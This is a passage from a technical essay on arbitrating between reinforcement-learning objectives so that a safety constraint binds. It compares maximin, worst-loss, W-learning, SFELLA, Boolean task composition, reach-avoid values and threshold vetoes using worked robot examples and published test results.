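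Rescaling Q-values separately in each state, from the lowest to the highest, is worse than fixing the ranges in advance, although fixing them takes knowledge that the designer may not have. With separate rescaling, each learner's lowest-valued action scores 0 in every state, no matter how little the actions differ. At night, when the corridor is empty, the constraint values might be −0.002 for the shortcut, −0.001 for the detour and 0 for waiting. Rescaling turns them into 0, 0.5 and 1, and the robot avoids a shortcut that is practically harmless. If the true values are all zero, an estimation error of a thousandth is enough to have the same effect.

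When two learners rank two actions in opposite orders, each action's lowest score is 0, so the rule can't choose between them. With more learners, it is more likely that every action is ranked last by at least one learner. Rescaling in each state also hides real danger, because constraint values of −80, −79 and −78 become 0, 0.5 and 1, just as the values for the empty corridor do.

### The spoiler problem

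Humphrys, in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, a chapter of his thesis, considered the maximin rule for raw Q-values and called it fairly sensible, but decided against it. He objected that a single learner with very low values for every action would always have the lowest values, so it alone would determine what the agent did, even if it could achieve nothing in that state. The agent would then act more or less at random.

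Adding a third learner, for the robot's battery, shows the problem. Suppose the battery is nearly empty, no charger is in reach, and this learner's values are −19.9 for the shortcut, −20 for the detour and −20.1 for waiting. These are now the lowest scores, so the robot takes the shortcut to gain 0.1 on an objective it cannot meet, despite a difference of 7 in expected harm.

The goal learner can also distort the choice. Many designers encourage speed by penalizing the goal learner for each step until the robot arrives. Suppose this lowers all three goal values by 60, to −50, −53 and −58. The goal learner's preferences are unchanged, and the sum rule would still pick the detour, since every total falls by the same amount. But under the minimum-preference rule on raw values, the goal values are now the lowest. The robot therefore switches from always waiting to taking the shortcut, and the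 constraint no longer has any effect.

Under this formula, the learner with the lowest numbers determines the decision. Whether that is the constraint learner depends on where each learner's zero happens to lie, so a designer who is happy for the constraint learner to dominate can't rely on the formula to ensure it.

### Counting losses instead of values

Humphrys preferred a rule that looks at what each learner would lose. A learner's loss from an action is the value of its own favourite action minus the value of the action in question. The arbiter takes the action for which the largest loss of any learner is smallest:

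$$a^*=\arg\min_{a}\;\max_{i}\Big[\max_{b}Q_i(s,b)-Q_i(s,a)\Big]$$

He called this "pure Minimize the Worst Unhappiness". It has the same form as the minimax-regret rule in decision theory, with learners in place of possible states of the world. For the robot, the worst-loss rule gives the following result:

| Action | Goal loss | Constraint loss | Worst loss | Worst loss with goal values × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
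| Shortcut | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Detour | 3 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Wait | 8 | 0 | 8 | 40 |

The rule solves the spoiler problem, and the robot takes the detour without any rescaling. Adding a constant to all of a learner's values doesn't change its losses, so the goal learner that is penalized for each step causes no problem. Neither does the battery learner, whose losses are only 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

The robot can still violate the constraint under this rule. If the goal values are five times as large, the goal learner loses 15 from the detour, more than the 8 the constraint learner loses from the shortcut, so the robot takes the shortcut. It switches to the shortcut when the goal values have grown by a factor of 8/3, or about 2.7, compared with 2.3 under the sum rule. Humphrys acknowledged that a single learner can still take over if the differences between its Q-values are big enough.

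With more than two learners, the worst-loss rule and the sum rule can differ a lot. Minimizing the sum of the losses would select the same action as maximizing the sum of the Q-values, since each learner's best value is the same for every action the arbiter considers. The worst-loss rule depends only on the largest single loss, however many learners lose. Humphrys noted that one learner losing 0.5 counts for more than three losing 0.3 each. This helps a lone constraint learner among many goal learners, whose small gains could together outweigh its loss in a sum.

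Another weakness of the worst-loss rule, which it shares with variance voting, is that adding a new action can change the choice between the old ones. Suppose the robot could also drive through a shop at full speed, with a goal value of 20 and a constraint value of −30. This becomes the goal learner's highest-valued action, so its loss on each old action rises by 10. The worst losses become 10 for the shortcut, 13 for the detour, 18 for waiting and 30 for the shop. The robot now takes the shortcut instead of the detour, even though it does not choose the new action.

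### W-learning

The worst-loss rule can be applied directly only if each learner can value every action that another learner might propose. Sometimes a learner can't, for example when separately written learners use different sets of actions. Humphrys introduced W-learning in 1995 for such cases. Each learner *i* suggests its favourite action $a_i$ with a weight $W_i(s)$, and the agent executes the suggestion with the highest weight. The weight is an estimate of how much the learner loses when the agent does not follow its suggestion.

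The learners find this out by losing. After each step, every learner except the winner moves its weight towards the difference between what it expected from its own suggestion and what it got instead:

$$W_i(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,W_i(s)+\alpha\Big[Q_i(s,a_i)-\big(r_i+\gamma\max_{b}Q_i(s',b)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_i$ and the new state $s'$ result from the winner's action. The winner keeps its weight unchanged. Its loss would be zero because its own action was taken, so updating would lower its weight until another learner overtook it, and the lead would keep switching between learners. The weights start at zero or below because the winner's weight is never corrected, so a learner that began with too high a weight might never lose the lead.

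If the learners do share a set of actions, the agent can hold this competition within a single time step, a method Humphrys called Negotiated W-learning. A randomly chosen learner leads first, with a weight of zero. Each of the others calculates how much it would lose if the agent took the leader's suggested action, and the one with the largest loss takes over if that loss exceeds the leader's weight. This repeats until no learner's loss exceeds the leader's weight.

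In the robot example, if the goal learner leads first, the constraint learner loses 8 and takes over. The goal learner then also loses 8, but it would have to lose more than 8 to retake the lead, so the robot waits. If the constraint learner leads first, the roles are reversed and the robot takes the shortcut. The outcome therefore depends on which learner is randomly chosen to lead first. The robot never takes the detour because neither learner suggests it. If the goal values are five times as large, the goal learner always wins.

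Humphrys concluded that an agent whose learners share their actions should use the worst-loss rule itself. He compared the W-learning process to a town hall meeting where everyone but one person agrees. Giving that person their way may annoy somebody else even more, and so on. The process can stop at an action that is better than the previous leader's but not the best available. However, it isn't affected by conflicts that never arise. In his example, two learners would each lose 1 if the other won, but the process can settle on a third learner's action, with which no learner loses more than 0.3.

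A constraint learner's weight can also be unreliable because of the illusion of control, in which its update assumes that the robot will take the learner's own best next action. In the two-step corridor, the constraint learner assigns no loss to entering because it assumes the robot will then turn back. Once the robot is inside, turning back means a loss of 10 for the goal learner and driving on means a loss of 8 for the constraint learner, so the robot drives on.

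The other reason is that a learner that sees only part of the state has to use one weight for many different situations. Humphrys gives the example of a learner that detects only smoke. The dirt-seeking learner's action sometimes suits it and sometimes doesn't, for no reason it can detect, so its weight averages over all these cases. If the goal learner's suggestion would do 8 units of harm in one case out of ten and none in the others, the constraint learner's weight settles near 0.8, which may be too low to stop the robot in the harmful case.

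### The house robot

Humphrys compared the methods in a simulated house, where a robot has to vacuum dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. It scores 1 point for picking up dirt and 5 for putting out a fire, and loses 1 for getting in the way of the family, with smaller amounts for other events. A single learner would need a table of about 10.8 million Q-values to cover every combination of state and action, so Humphrys used neural networks for that learner instead.

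| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program with a strict order of goals | 8.612 |
| W-learning, weights based on part of the state | 13.446 |
| Separate learners with a learned switch | 13.641 |
| W-learning, weights based on the full state | 14.871 |
| Follow the learner with the highest Q-value | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

Negotiated W-learning did best, with only 1,440 stored values across all eight learners, and usually found a winner in two or three rounds. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Humphrys tuned the learners' reward sizes for all the W-learning methods and the highest-Q-value method. He used a genetic algorithm, a search that combines and varies earlier solutions, with the overall score as its target. The single learner had no such rewards to tune. The comparison also omits the maximin and worst-loss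 rules, and the sum rule, which Humphrys described but did not test.

The test also provides little evidence about constraints. Keeping out of the family's way was one item in a total, and the results don't show how often the robot failed at it. Even the runner-up could handle a constraint badly. It takes the action with the highest single Q-value of any learner, as Humphrys explains in *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)*. A constraint learner whose values are never positive could win only if no other learner expected any gain. Our robot would therefore take the shortcut every time, the opposite of what it does under the minimum-preference rule with the same raw values.

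Humphrys expected this method to do worse than it did. In his example, one learner values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and another values them at 0 and 0.9. The agent takes the first action because 1.1 is the highest single value. The second action would have been worth 0.9 more to the second learner and only 0.1 less to the first. Humphrys thinks such cases were rare in the house because the learners' goals mostly involved moving towards or away from things. If two moves were nearly equal for one learner, they usually pointed in similar directions and were nearly equal for the others too.

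### Versions with neural networks

W-learning with tables does not scale to large state spaces. Hribar, Hackett and Dusparic (2023), in *Deep W-Networks*, replaced the tables of Q-values and weights with neural networks. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) applies their method to a web server that adjusts its own configuration. One learner is trained to keep response times short and another to keep the cost of the configuration low. The weight networks start training after the Q-networks because a loss measured against a poor forecast is not very informative. The arbiter still follows the suggestion with the highest weight, so it can't pick a compromise that no learner suggested.

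More recent work combines objectives in other ways. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026), a controller learns from a single higher-level goal how much weight to give each objective in each state, and the agent maximises the weighted sum of Q-values. Whether a safety objective keeps its weight when it conflicts with the higher-level goal therefore depends on how the designer wrote that goal. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) uses welfare functions, which turn the values of all objectives into one measure of how good and how fair an outcome is. Its theoretical analysis deals with concave, piecewise-linear functions, which include the minimum. But fairness between objectives is a different aim from protecting one of them, so a fair policy may sacrifice some safety to help a neglected task.

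### Softer minima

Smith and colleagues wanted an agent that avoids large losses on any objective but doesn't ignore everything except the lowest value. Their arbiter transforms each Q-value with a curve that is steep for negative values and flat for positive ones, then adds the results. The simplest of these curves, which they call ELA (exponential loss aversion), is

$$f(x)=1-e^{-x}$$

Its connection with the minimum is close. Ranking actions by the sum of $1-e^{-x_i}$ is the same as ranking them by $-\ln\sum_i e^{-x_i}$, and for *n* learners

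$$\min_i x_i-\ln n\;\le\;-\ln\sum_i e^{-x_i}\;\le\;\min_i x_i$$

With *n* learners, the chosen action's minimum value is therefore at most ln *n* below the highest minimum value of any available action. For two learners, this margin is about 0.7.

ELA has almost no sensitivity to gains once a value is well above zero. The curve on which Smith and colleagues concentrate, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), uses a logarithm for positive values instead:

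$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1)&\text{if }x>0\\[2pt]1-e^{-x}&\text{if }x\le 0\end{cases}$$

For the robot, SFELLA gives the shortcut a total of about −2,978, the detour 0.36 and waiting 1.10, so the robot still waits. Halving the constraint values changes the totals to about −51, 1.43 and 1.10, and the robot takes the detour. Multiplying the goal values by any factor cannot make it choose the shortcut in either case. The shortcut's goal value is five times that of waiting, so the logarithm limits its advantage over waiting to ln 5, or about 1.6. In practice, the constraint therefore rules out actions that cause large harms, but the penalty for smaller harms is modest and a large enough gain can outweigh it.

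Because the curve is applied to Q-values, which are already averages, it can't distinguish a rare disaster from a frequent nuisance with the same expected harm. Applying the curve to each reward before the learners average over outcomes would distinguish them, but the learners would then be estimating averages of the transformed rewards instead of the original ones.

### Tests against a safety threshold

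Smith and colleagues tested these functions in four small gridworlds from earlier research on low-impact agents, which should reach a goal without unnecessary side effects. Each agent had one reward for performance and another for avoiding side effects, which the researchers called alignment.

- In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and can hold two at once, but then it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each tile. A dropped bottle breaks. UnbreakableBottles is the same except that the agent can pick the bottle up again.
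- In Doors, the quickest route goes through doors that the agent should close behind it.
- In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The quick push leaves the box stuck in a corner for good, while a slower route lets the agent put it back.

The rival agent used a thresholded alignment objective, which first secures a set level of alignment and only then improves performance. The researchers scored both agents by a separate measure that deducts points for lasting side effects, such as 50 for a bottle left behind. They later repeated the tests with 100 runs for each condition. The table below shows average scores during 5,000 episodes of learning.

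| Gridworld | SFELLA, first tests | Threshold, first tests | SFELLA, repeated | Threshold, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 5.57 | 2.55 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.44 | 26.40 | 27.99 | 27.09 |
| Doors | 4.31 | 4.51 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| Sokoban | 11.06 | 10.91 | −10.29 | 10.76 |

SFELLA kept its lead in BreakableBottles but not its good result in Sokoban. The threshold agent lost points in BreakableBottles because it often stalled early in training, while it was still exploring at random and every way of finishing the task seemed to carry too high a risk of dropping a bottle. SFELLA, which always gives performance some influence, learned faster.

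These scores combine performance with side effects. The first tests used nine versions of each environment, with different reward sizes. On the alignment reward alone, SFELLA did better than the threshold agent in eight versions of BreakableBottles but worse in all nine versions of UnbreakableBottles. Smith and colleagues suggest that SFELLA responds more strongly to the heavier penalties in BreakableBottles, where the agent cannot undo a mistake.

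For a constraint, the more important test is what the trained agents do when the task pays more. In the repeated tests, the researchers multiplied the performance reward by 100. The average scores after learning were:

| Gridworld | Sum rule | SFELLA | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 16.25 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 43.70 | 33.23 | 43.65 |
| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
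| Sokoban | −4.00 | 3.04 | 40.00 |

The sum rule failed in three of the four gridworlds, as one would expect from a fixed weight. SFELLA still worked with the larger reward in BreakableBottles and Doors but not in Sokoban, where an agent scores 40 if it takes the slow route and −4 if it leaves the box in the corner. With the larger reward, SFELLA averaged 3.04 in Sokoban, which is what 16 runs at 40 and 84 at −4 would produce. With the original reward, it averaged 4.36, which corresponds to only 19 runs in 100 at 40. The threshold agent scored 40 with both rewards.

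Shrinking the alignment reward to a hundredth of its original size made all three rules fail in Doors and Sokoban. The penalties shrank but the threshold didn't, so the side effects no longer crossed it. A threshold can keep working however large the task reward grows, but only if the constraint values keep their scale.

Adding more objectives brings back the problem of the robot that always waits. Smith and colleagues point out that with enough objectives, every action may be bad for at least one of them, and an agent following the maximin rule will prefer to do nothing. They call this decision paralysis and suggest that the agent ask a human overseer for help when its loss-averse rule blocks an action that a plain sum would have chosen and it has no other usable plan. If both rules agree, even on doing nothing, the agent doesn't need to ask.

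## When the minimum of two values is the value of doing both

Much of the trouble with the minimum-preference rule is that progress on a task and harm from a collision have no common unit. Probabilities avoid this problem because they all run from 0 to 1. Suppose the goal learner estimates the probability *p* that the robot reaches its destination after an action, and the constraint learner estimates the probability *q* that it never causes a collision. But even if both estimates are exactly right, the lower one is usually not the probability that the robot reaches its destination without a collision.

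### Bounds on joint success

Assume first that both learners evaluate the same policy. The robot cannot do both things more often than it does either one, so the joint probability is at most the lower of *p* and *q*. The probability of failing at one or the other is at most (1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*), which gives a lower bound:

$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(p,q)$$

If *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, the probability that the robot does both is between 0.7 and 0.8. If *p* and *q* are both 0.5, it is between 0 and 0.5. Multiplying *p* and *q* gives the correct probability only if success at one doesn't change the probability of success at the other, which is unlikely when the fast routes are also the dangerous ones.

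The minimum-preference rule therefore ranks actions by the highest possible probability of doing both, while the sum rule, which uses *p* + *q*, ranks them by the lowest possible probability, as long as that is above zero. If one action has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and another has 0.7 and 0.7, the sum rule chooses the first, whose probability of doing both is at least 0.5, compared with at least 0.4 for the second. The minimum-preference rule chooses the second, whose probability of doing both could be as high as 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the first. The two probabilities alone don't determine which action is better.

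### A fork in the road

The lower bound fails if each learner evaluates its own best policy, as in Q-learning. Suppose action *a* takes the robot to a fork. The left branch leads to the destination but always causes a collision, and the right branch is safe but never reaches the destination. Action *b* leads to a road where the robot reaches the destination safely with probability 0.6 and otherwise collides without reaching it.

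| Action | Goal learner | Constraint learner | Minimum | True chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

This is the illusion of control again. The arbiter picks *a*, and the robot then has no chance of doing both. With these numbers, the other rules also pick *a*. Its sum is 2 rather than 1.2, its worst loss is 0 rather than 0.4, and a threshold veto would not remove an action that the constraint learner rates as perfectly safe.

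*Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives two similar examples. In one, a player can, from some positions, either hit a piñata or avoid hitting the friend holding it, but not both. In the other, a boat drifting down a river towards two islands can land on either, but the current is too strong for it to cross from one to the other.

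Training both learners on the arbiter's real choices only partly helps. At the fork, each branch's lowest score is 0, so the minimum-preference rule must break a tie. If it always breaks the tie the same way, one learner's value for *a* falls to 0 and the robot correctly takes *b*. If it tosses a coin, both learners correctly value *a* at 0.5, although the true chance of doing both is still 0. The robot would then take *a* over any action *b* that has a less than 0.5 chance of doing both.

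### Composing tasks by their endpoints

The values at the fork are misleading because each learner reports only its best outcome and leaves out where that outcome occurs. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, define tasks that an agent can combine with the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". For this, each learner stores an extended Q-value, $\bar Q_i(s,g,a)$, which is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then ending the run at a particular endpoint *g*. A large penalty applies if the run ends anywhere else. To carry out two tasks at once, the agent takes the minimum separately for each endpoint and only then looks for the best endpoint:

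$$a^*=\arg\max_a\,\max_g\,\min_i\,\bar Q_i(s,g,a)$$

A deterministic version of the fork shows the difference. An endpoint gives a reward of 1 if it satisfies a learner's task and 0 if it doesn't, and each step subtracts 0.1. Both branches after *a* take two steps. Action *b* now always leads to a safe destination, but takes four steps.

| Action and endpoint | Goal learner | Constraint learner | Minimum |
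|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, unsafe destination | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| *a*, safe dead end | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| *b*, safe destination | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary Q-values keep only the best endpoint for each learner, so both learners would value *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.6, and the robot would take *a*. The robot takes *b* instead if the learners keep the endpoints separate.

In this setting, the minimum is exact. The cheapest route to a given endpoint is the same for both learners, because the steps cost them the same. If *C* is the cost of that route and $r_i(g)$ is what the endpoint pays learner *i*, then

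$$\min_i\,[\,r_i(g)-C(s,a,g)\,]=\min_i r_i(g)-C(s,a,g)$$

The right-hand side is the value of a single task that pays 1 only at endpoints that satisfy both learners.

*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) lists the assumptions. Actions have deterministic outcomes, there is no discounting, all tasks share the same set of endpoints, rewards before the end are the same for every task, and the reward at an endpoint can take only one of two values. Chance or discounting can make the best route to an endpoint depend on the reward there, so two learners may store different routes to the same endpoint. *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024) notes that later work by Nangue Tasse's group has extended composition to settings with chance and discounting.

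The more serious limit for safety is that these tasks specify only where a run ends. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a waste truck that must keep out of residential areas when it carries hazardous waste. In the original algebra, "not residential" only prevents the truck from ending its route in a residential area, so it may still drive through one.

### Two meanings of a safe route

Leahy and colleagues add penalties for what happens on the way to the goal and distinguish two kinds of safe route. A minimum-violation route reaches the goal while entering as few other labelled regions as possible. A prioritised-safety route never enters specified regions and enters as few of the others as it can. If some route enters no unwanted region, both versions are meant to take it.

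Each penalty is η times the next smaller one. With a step penalty of 0.1 and η = 20, the penalty is 2 for entering an unwanted region and 40 for entering a forbidden one. η has to be at least as large as the longest detour the agent might need, so that the total penalty for any detour is smaller than the penalty for a single breach. Leahy and colleagues say that η is unknown in practice, so a designer has to estimate it or choose a very large value, which slows learning.

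They prove that the minimum still composes minimum-violation tasks correctly if the values are optimal, actions have deterministic outcomes, and at least one endpoint satisfies both tasks. However, this is a weak form of safety. In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) say that their policies put reaching the goal first and, when necessary, violate safety as little as possible.

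Prioritised safety is stricter but harder to compose. In one test, the agent had to reach a cell labelled both A and B while avoiding C and D. From some cells, every route crossed C, D or a third region, E. The minimum-violation agent went through D because it treated all unwanted regions alike. An agent that combined two separately trained learners, one for avoiding C and one for avoiding D, moved back and forth forever from some cells. Each learner had stored only its own best route to the goal, and the two routes conflicted. A single learner trained to avoid both C and D took the correct route through E.

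Leahy and colleagues chose this grid to cause the problem, and they say that combining separate learners often works. But their guarantee holds only if the designer either trains each combination of prohibitions in advance or stores extra values for routes through particular regions. Even then, the agent may move back and forth if no route avoids the forbidden states.

The size of the penalties also matters when there is no safe route. In the example above, the penalty for entering a forbidden cell is 40, the same as for ending at the wrong place. If the only way to the goal crosses a single forbidden cell, crossing it and collecting the goal reward can therefore score better than stopping somewhere safe.

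Leahy and colleagues also ran the method in a game with image input and in a three-dimensional physics simulation where, for example, the agent avoided a purple object on its way to a sphere. They demonstrated the best policies from four random seeds and reported no violation rates for them. They also found that the penalties made training harder. In the game, they first taught the agent to reach items and added the penalties later.

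### Carrying the minimum through time

Another way to get the value of doing both is to take the minimum inside the learning problem. This comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can reach a target or stay out of danger. Its values depend on the best or worst moment of a run instead of on a sum of rewards.

Let $r(s)$ be positive inside the goal region and negative outside it, and let $d(s)$ be the distance to the nearest hazard, with negative values inside the hazard. The avoid value is the smallest distance that the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe:

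$$V_A(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_t\,d(s_t)$$

A learner can compute this one step at a time, because the smallest distance over a whole run is the lower of the present distance and the smallest later one. If $s'$ is the state that follows action *a*, then

$$V_A(s)=\min\big\{d(s),\;\max_a V_A(s')\big\}$$

A single very close approach sets the value for the whole run, however safe the other steps are. In an ordinary Q-value, safe steps or a discount factor could offset the close approach.

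Sharpless and colleagues study the task of reaching a goal and staying safe forever, including after arrival. Its value is

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\,\min\Big\{\max_t r(s_t),\;\min_t d(s_t)\Big\}$$

The value of doing both is positive exactly when a single plan enters the goal region and never touches a hazard. Taking the minimum of two separately learned values reverses the order of the calculation, because each value is maximized over plans before the minimum is taken. The result can overestimate the true value, as it does at the fork, but never underestimate it.

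Their main theorem shows how to compute the correct value in two stages. The first stage learns $V_A$. The second learns an ordinary reach-avoid task, in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid hazards until it arrives, but with a modified reward:

$$\tilde r(s)=\min\{r(s),\,V_A(s)\}$$

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\max\big[\tilde r(s),\;\max_a V(s')\big],\;d(s)\Big\}$$

A goal state now counts as a success only if the agent can stay safe afterward. At the fork, let the unsafe destination have *r* = 1 and $V_A$ = −1, and let the safe dead end have *r* = −1 and $V_A$ = 1. The modified reward is −1 in both places, so action *a* is worth −1. If action *b* leads to a destination with *r* = 1 and $V_A$ = 0.5, then *b* is worth 0.5 and the robot takes it.

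The two stages fit together because the goal no longer matters after arrival. $V_A$ assumes that the agent will do whatever is best for safety from then on, and the agent is free to do so. The constraint learner made the same assumption in the two-step corridor, but it was wrong there because the robot still had a goal to pursue.

The agent needs some memory because, from the same place, it may have to cross a risky area if it hasn't reached the goal yet and avoid that area if it has. Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state, the best goal value and the worst safety margin so far, and prove that no further information about the past would improve the best achievable value. The theorem assumes that there is a finite number of states and that each action has only one possible outcome in each state.

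### Whether the joint value makes a constraint bind

If a safe way to the goal exists, the constraint holds regardless of the goal's scale. The highest joint value is then positive, and every plan with a positive value avoids the hazards. Multiplying *r* by 1,000 doesn't change its sign, so a plan that hits a hazard still can't be the best one. No weighted sum with fixed weights has this property.

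The guarantee fails when the agent cannot both reach the goal and avoid hazards. Suppose one plan stops 3 metres short of the goal and always stays a metre clear of hazards, so its value is min(−3, 1) = −3. Another plan reaches the goal but goes a metre into a hazard, so its value is min(1, −1) = −1. The second value is higher, so an agent that only maximises the joint value enters the hazard. A designer can prevent this by having the agent follow $V_A$ alone whenever the joint value isn't positive.

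### Tests on simulated robots

Sharpless and colleagues built the two stages into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training neural networks to choose actions. They tested the result, DOHJ-PPO, on four simulated machines. A fighter jet, for example, had to fly through a target area and then turn away before hitting a wall behind it. Other tasks had two goals, and the agent got credit for reaching one only if it could still reach the other.

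Across 1,000 runs per task, DOHJ-PPO came first or second in every task and environment against ten other methods. Most of those methods often achieved one of the two aims, but few achieved both in the harder environments. The comparison somewhat favours DOHJ-PPO, because several of the other methods were designed to maximise sums of rewards and had to be adapted to a task defined by best and worst moments.

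An earlier reach-avoid method illustrates why safety after arrival needs its own value. In a grid world where the agent drifts steadily upwards, the agent using this method reached the target without a collision but sometimes ended up where a later one was unavoidable. With the modified reward, the agent entered the target at places from which it could still avoid a later collision.

The researchers also added random disturbances to the movements of a two-legged running robot. Up to moderate noise, DOHJ-PPO's best success rate at reaching a goal and staying safe was 8 to 22 percentage points above the next-best method's. At the highest noise level, all methods did equally badly. The theorem doesn't cover these conditions, because the average of a minimum can be lower than the minimum of the averages. In the coin toss at the fork, for example, each aim succeeds half the time, but the two never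 succeed together.

### Longer instructions

*Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to instructions in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "eventually", "always" and "until". The value of an instruction to do one thing or another is the higher of the two separate values, since the agent can choose the option it does better. An instruction to do both generally can't be split into separate values this way, so the method rewrites it as a sequence of choices about what to do first while keeping the rest possible.

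The result is a graph of connected values. For two goals and a wall to avoid, it contains four: one for avoiding the wall, one for each goal alone, and one for both goals. If the agent may visit the goals in any order, the number of values roughly doubles with each added goal, so ten goals need about 1,000. If the order is fixed, a chain of values is enough, and in simulation the method reliably handled up to 128 targets in sequence. The method also ran on real machines. In one test, a drone and a four-legged robot herded three other drones through a narrow gap in a task that did not allow collisions.

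*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses when the agent should switch from one value in the graph to the next, which can depend on what the agent has already done. It also uses the values to filter an existing controller, so a drone can follow an unsafe task policy while the filter corrects it.

### The loss of independent modules

Exact composition loses some of the benefit of having separate learners. In the two-stage method, the avoid learner trains without information about the goal, so in theory a designer can train it once and use it with many tasks. But the second learner trains on min(*r*, $V_A$), so an existing goal learner trained only on *r* can't replace it, and the designer must retrain the second learner whenever $V_A$ changes.

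A new constraint also changes the first stage. If a robot between two approaching vehicles can dodge either one but not both, the minimum of the two avoid values overestimates its safety. The designer has to learn a new avoid value from the smaller of the two distances, min($d_1$, $d_2$). Boolean composition keeps the learners more independent, but each must store a value for every endpoint, and the prioritised-safety version may need a separate learner for each combination of prohibitions.

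In practice, even the avoid learner may depend on the task. DOHJ-PPO trains both learners together and starts the avoid learner's practice runs from states the joint learner has visited. An avoid learner trained alone might become very good at staying safe in a region with no goals, and its value estimates near the goal would then be poor. When Sharpless and colleagues removed these shared starting points, DOHJ-PPO did no better than standard methods.

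## Vetoes by threshold and by priority

Exact composition requires retraining the goal learner whenever the constraint changes. A veto can work with an existing goal learner because it limits the available actions without changing the goal values. The arbiter can set the cutoff at a fixed constraint value or at a fixed distance from the safest action's value.

A threshold veto with limit *L* takes these steps in every state:

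1. The constraint learner supplies a Q-value for each action.
2. The arbiter removes every action whose constraint value is below *L*.
3. If any actions remain, the arbiter executes the one with the highest goal value.
4. If none remains, the agent follows a fallback policy that the designer has set in advance.

A priority rule with slack τ measures each action against the safest one available:

1. The constraint learner supplies a Q-value for each action, and the arbiter finds the highest.
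2. The arbiter removes every action whose constraint value is more than τ below the highest.
3. The arbiter executes the remaining action with the highest goal value.

If τ is zero, the priority is strict. The robot then behaves as follows:

| Rule | Actions kept | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold veto, limit −2 | Detour, wait | Detour |
| Strict priority | Wait | Wait |
| Priority with slack 1 | Detour, wait | Detour |

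Rescaling the goal values changes none of these choices, because it affects neither which actions remain nor how the goal learner ranks them.

The two rules give different results when some danger is unavoidable. Suppose a crowded day lowers all three constraint values by 3, to −11, −4 and −3. The limit of −2 now removes every action, while a slack of 1 still keeps the detour and waiting. A priority rule always leaves at least one action, because the safest one always passes, but this can hide an emergency. If the values are −80, −79 and −78, the rule still lets the goal learner choose between the last two, without signalling that all three are dangerous.

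### When no action passes

Suppose a person steps out in front of the robot, and the constraint values are −5 for braking, −9 for swerving and −20 for driving on. None of them reaches the threshold of −2, so a veto by threshold alone leaves the arbiter no action to execute. The robot will keep moving while the program waits for an instruction.

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) studies vetoes in small simulated worlds. The title refers to computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI systems should care for people as a mother cares for her child. In one world, an agent can bring water to people who ask for it or earn a reward from a task of its own. The agent has two steps to answer a request, so a veto that forbids every action also leads to harm. Faulty learning, as well as real danger, can cause a veto to leave no permitted action. After Balogh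 trained one network further on another task without protecting its veto, the network forbade every action in 126 of 162 decision states.

A simple fallback is to take the least harmful action, which for the robot means braking. Balogh's main version of the veto does this. It rates actions from 0 to 1 and permits those that score at least 0.5. If none does, it permits only the highest-rated ones. The fallback needs more accurate ratings than the threshold does. In Balogh's example, the correct ratings are 0.2 for leaving a request unanswered and 0 for giving someone poisoned water. Estimates of 0.01 and 0.29 still place both actions below the threshold but reverse their order, so the agent gives someone poisoned water.

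An older method has the same fallback. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) describes a hungry donkey with two plates of food. When it goes to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. The donkey first has to eat enough to stay alive and should then lose as few plates as possible. The method caps the value of food at the amount the donkey needs, so the number of stolen plates decides between the policies that keep it alive.

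For the robot, this thresholded lexicographic ordering ranks actions by min($Q_{\text{constraint}}$, *L*) and breaks ties by the goal value. With *L* = −2, the shortcut scores −8, which rules it out. The other two actions tie at −2, and the robot takes the detour because it has the higher goal value. In front of the pedestrian, every action's constraint value is below *L*, so the same formula falls back to the action with the highest one, which is braking.

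The cap makes learning harder, because a learner can't in general calculate a capped total one step at a time. Gabor and colleagues use a lower estimate that a learner can calculate this way. Any policy that reaches the threshold by their estimate does reach it, but the method may miss the best of these policies.

A designer may prefer a dedicated fallback, such as a tested emergency-braking program. The fallback must be a policy rather than a single action, because the robot may need several steps to get out of danger. Braking has a value of −5 only if the robot continues to behave as safely as possible afterward. If the goal learner regains control after one step and accelerates, that value is too optimistic.

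### Which future the constraint learner should assume

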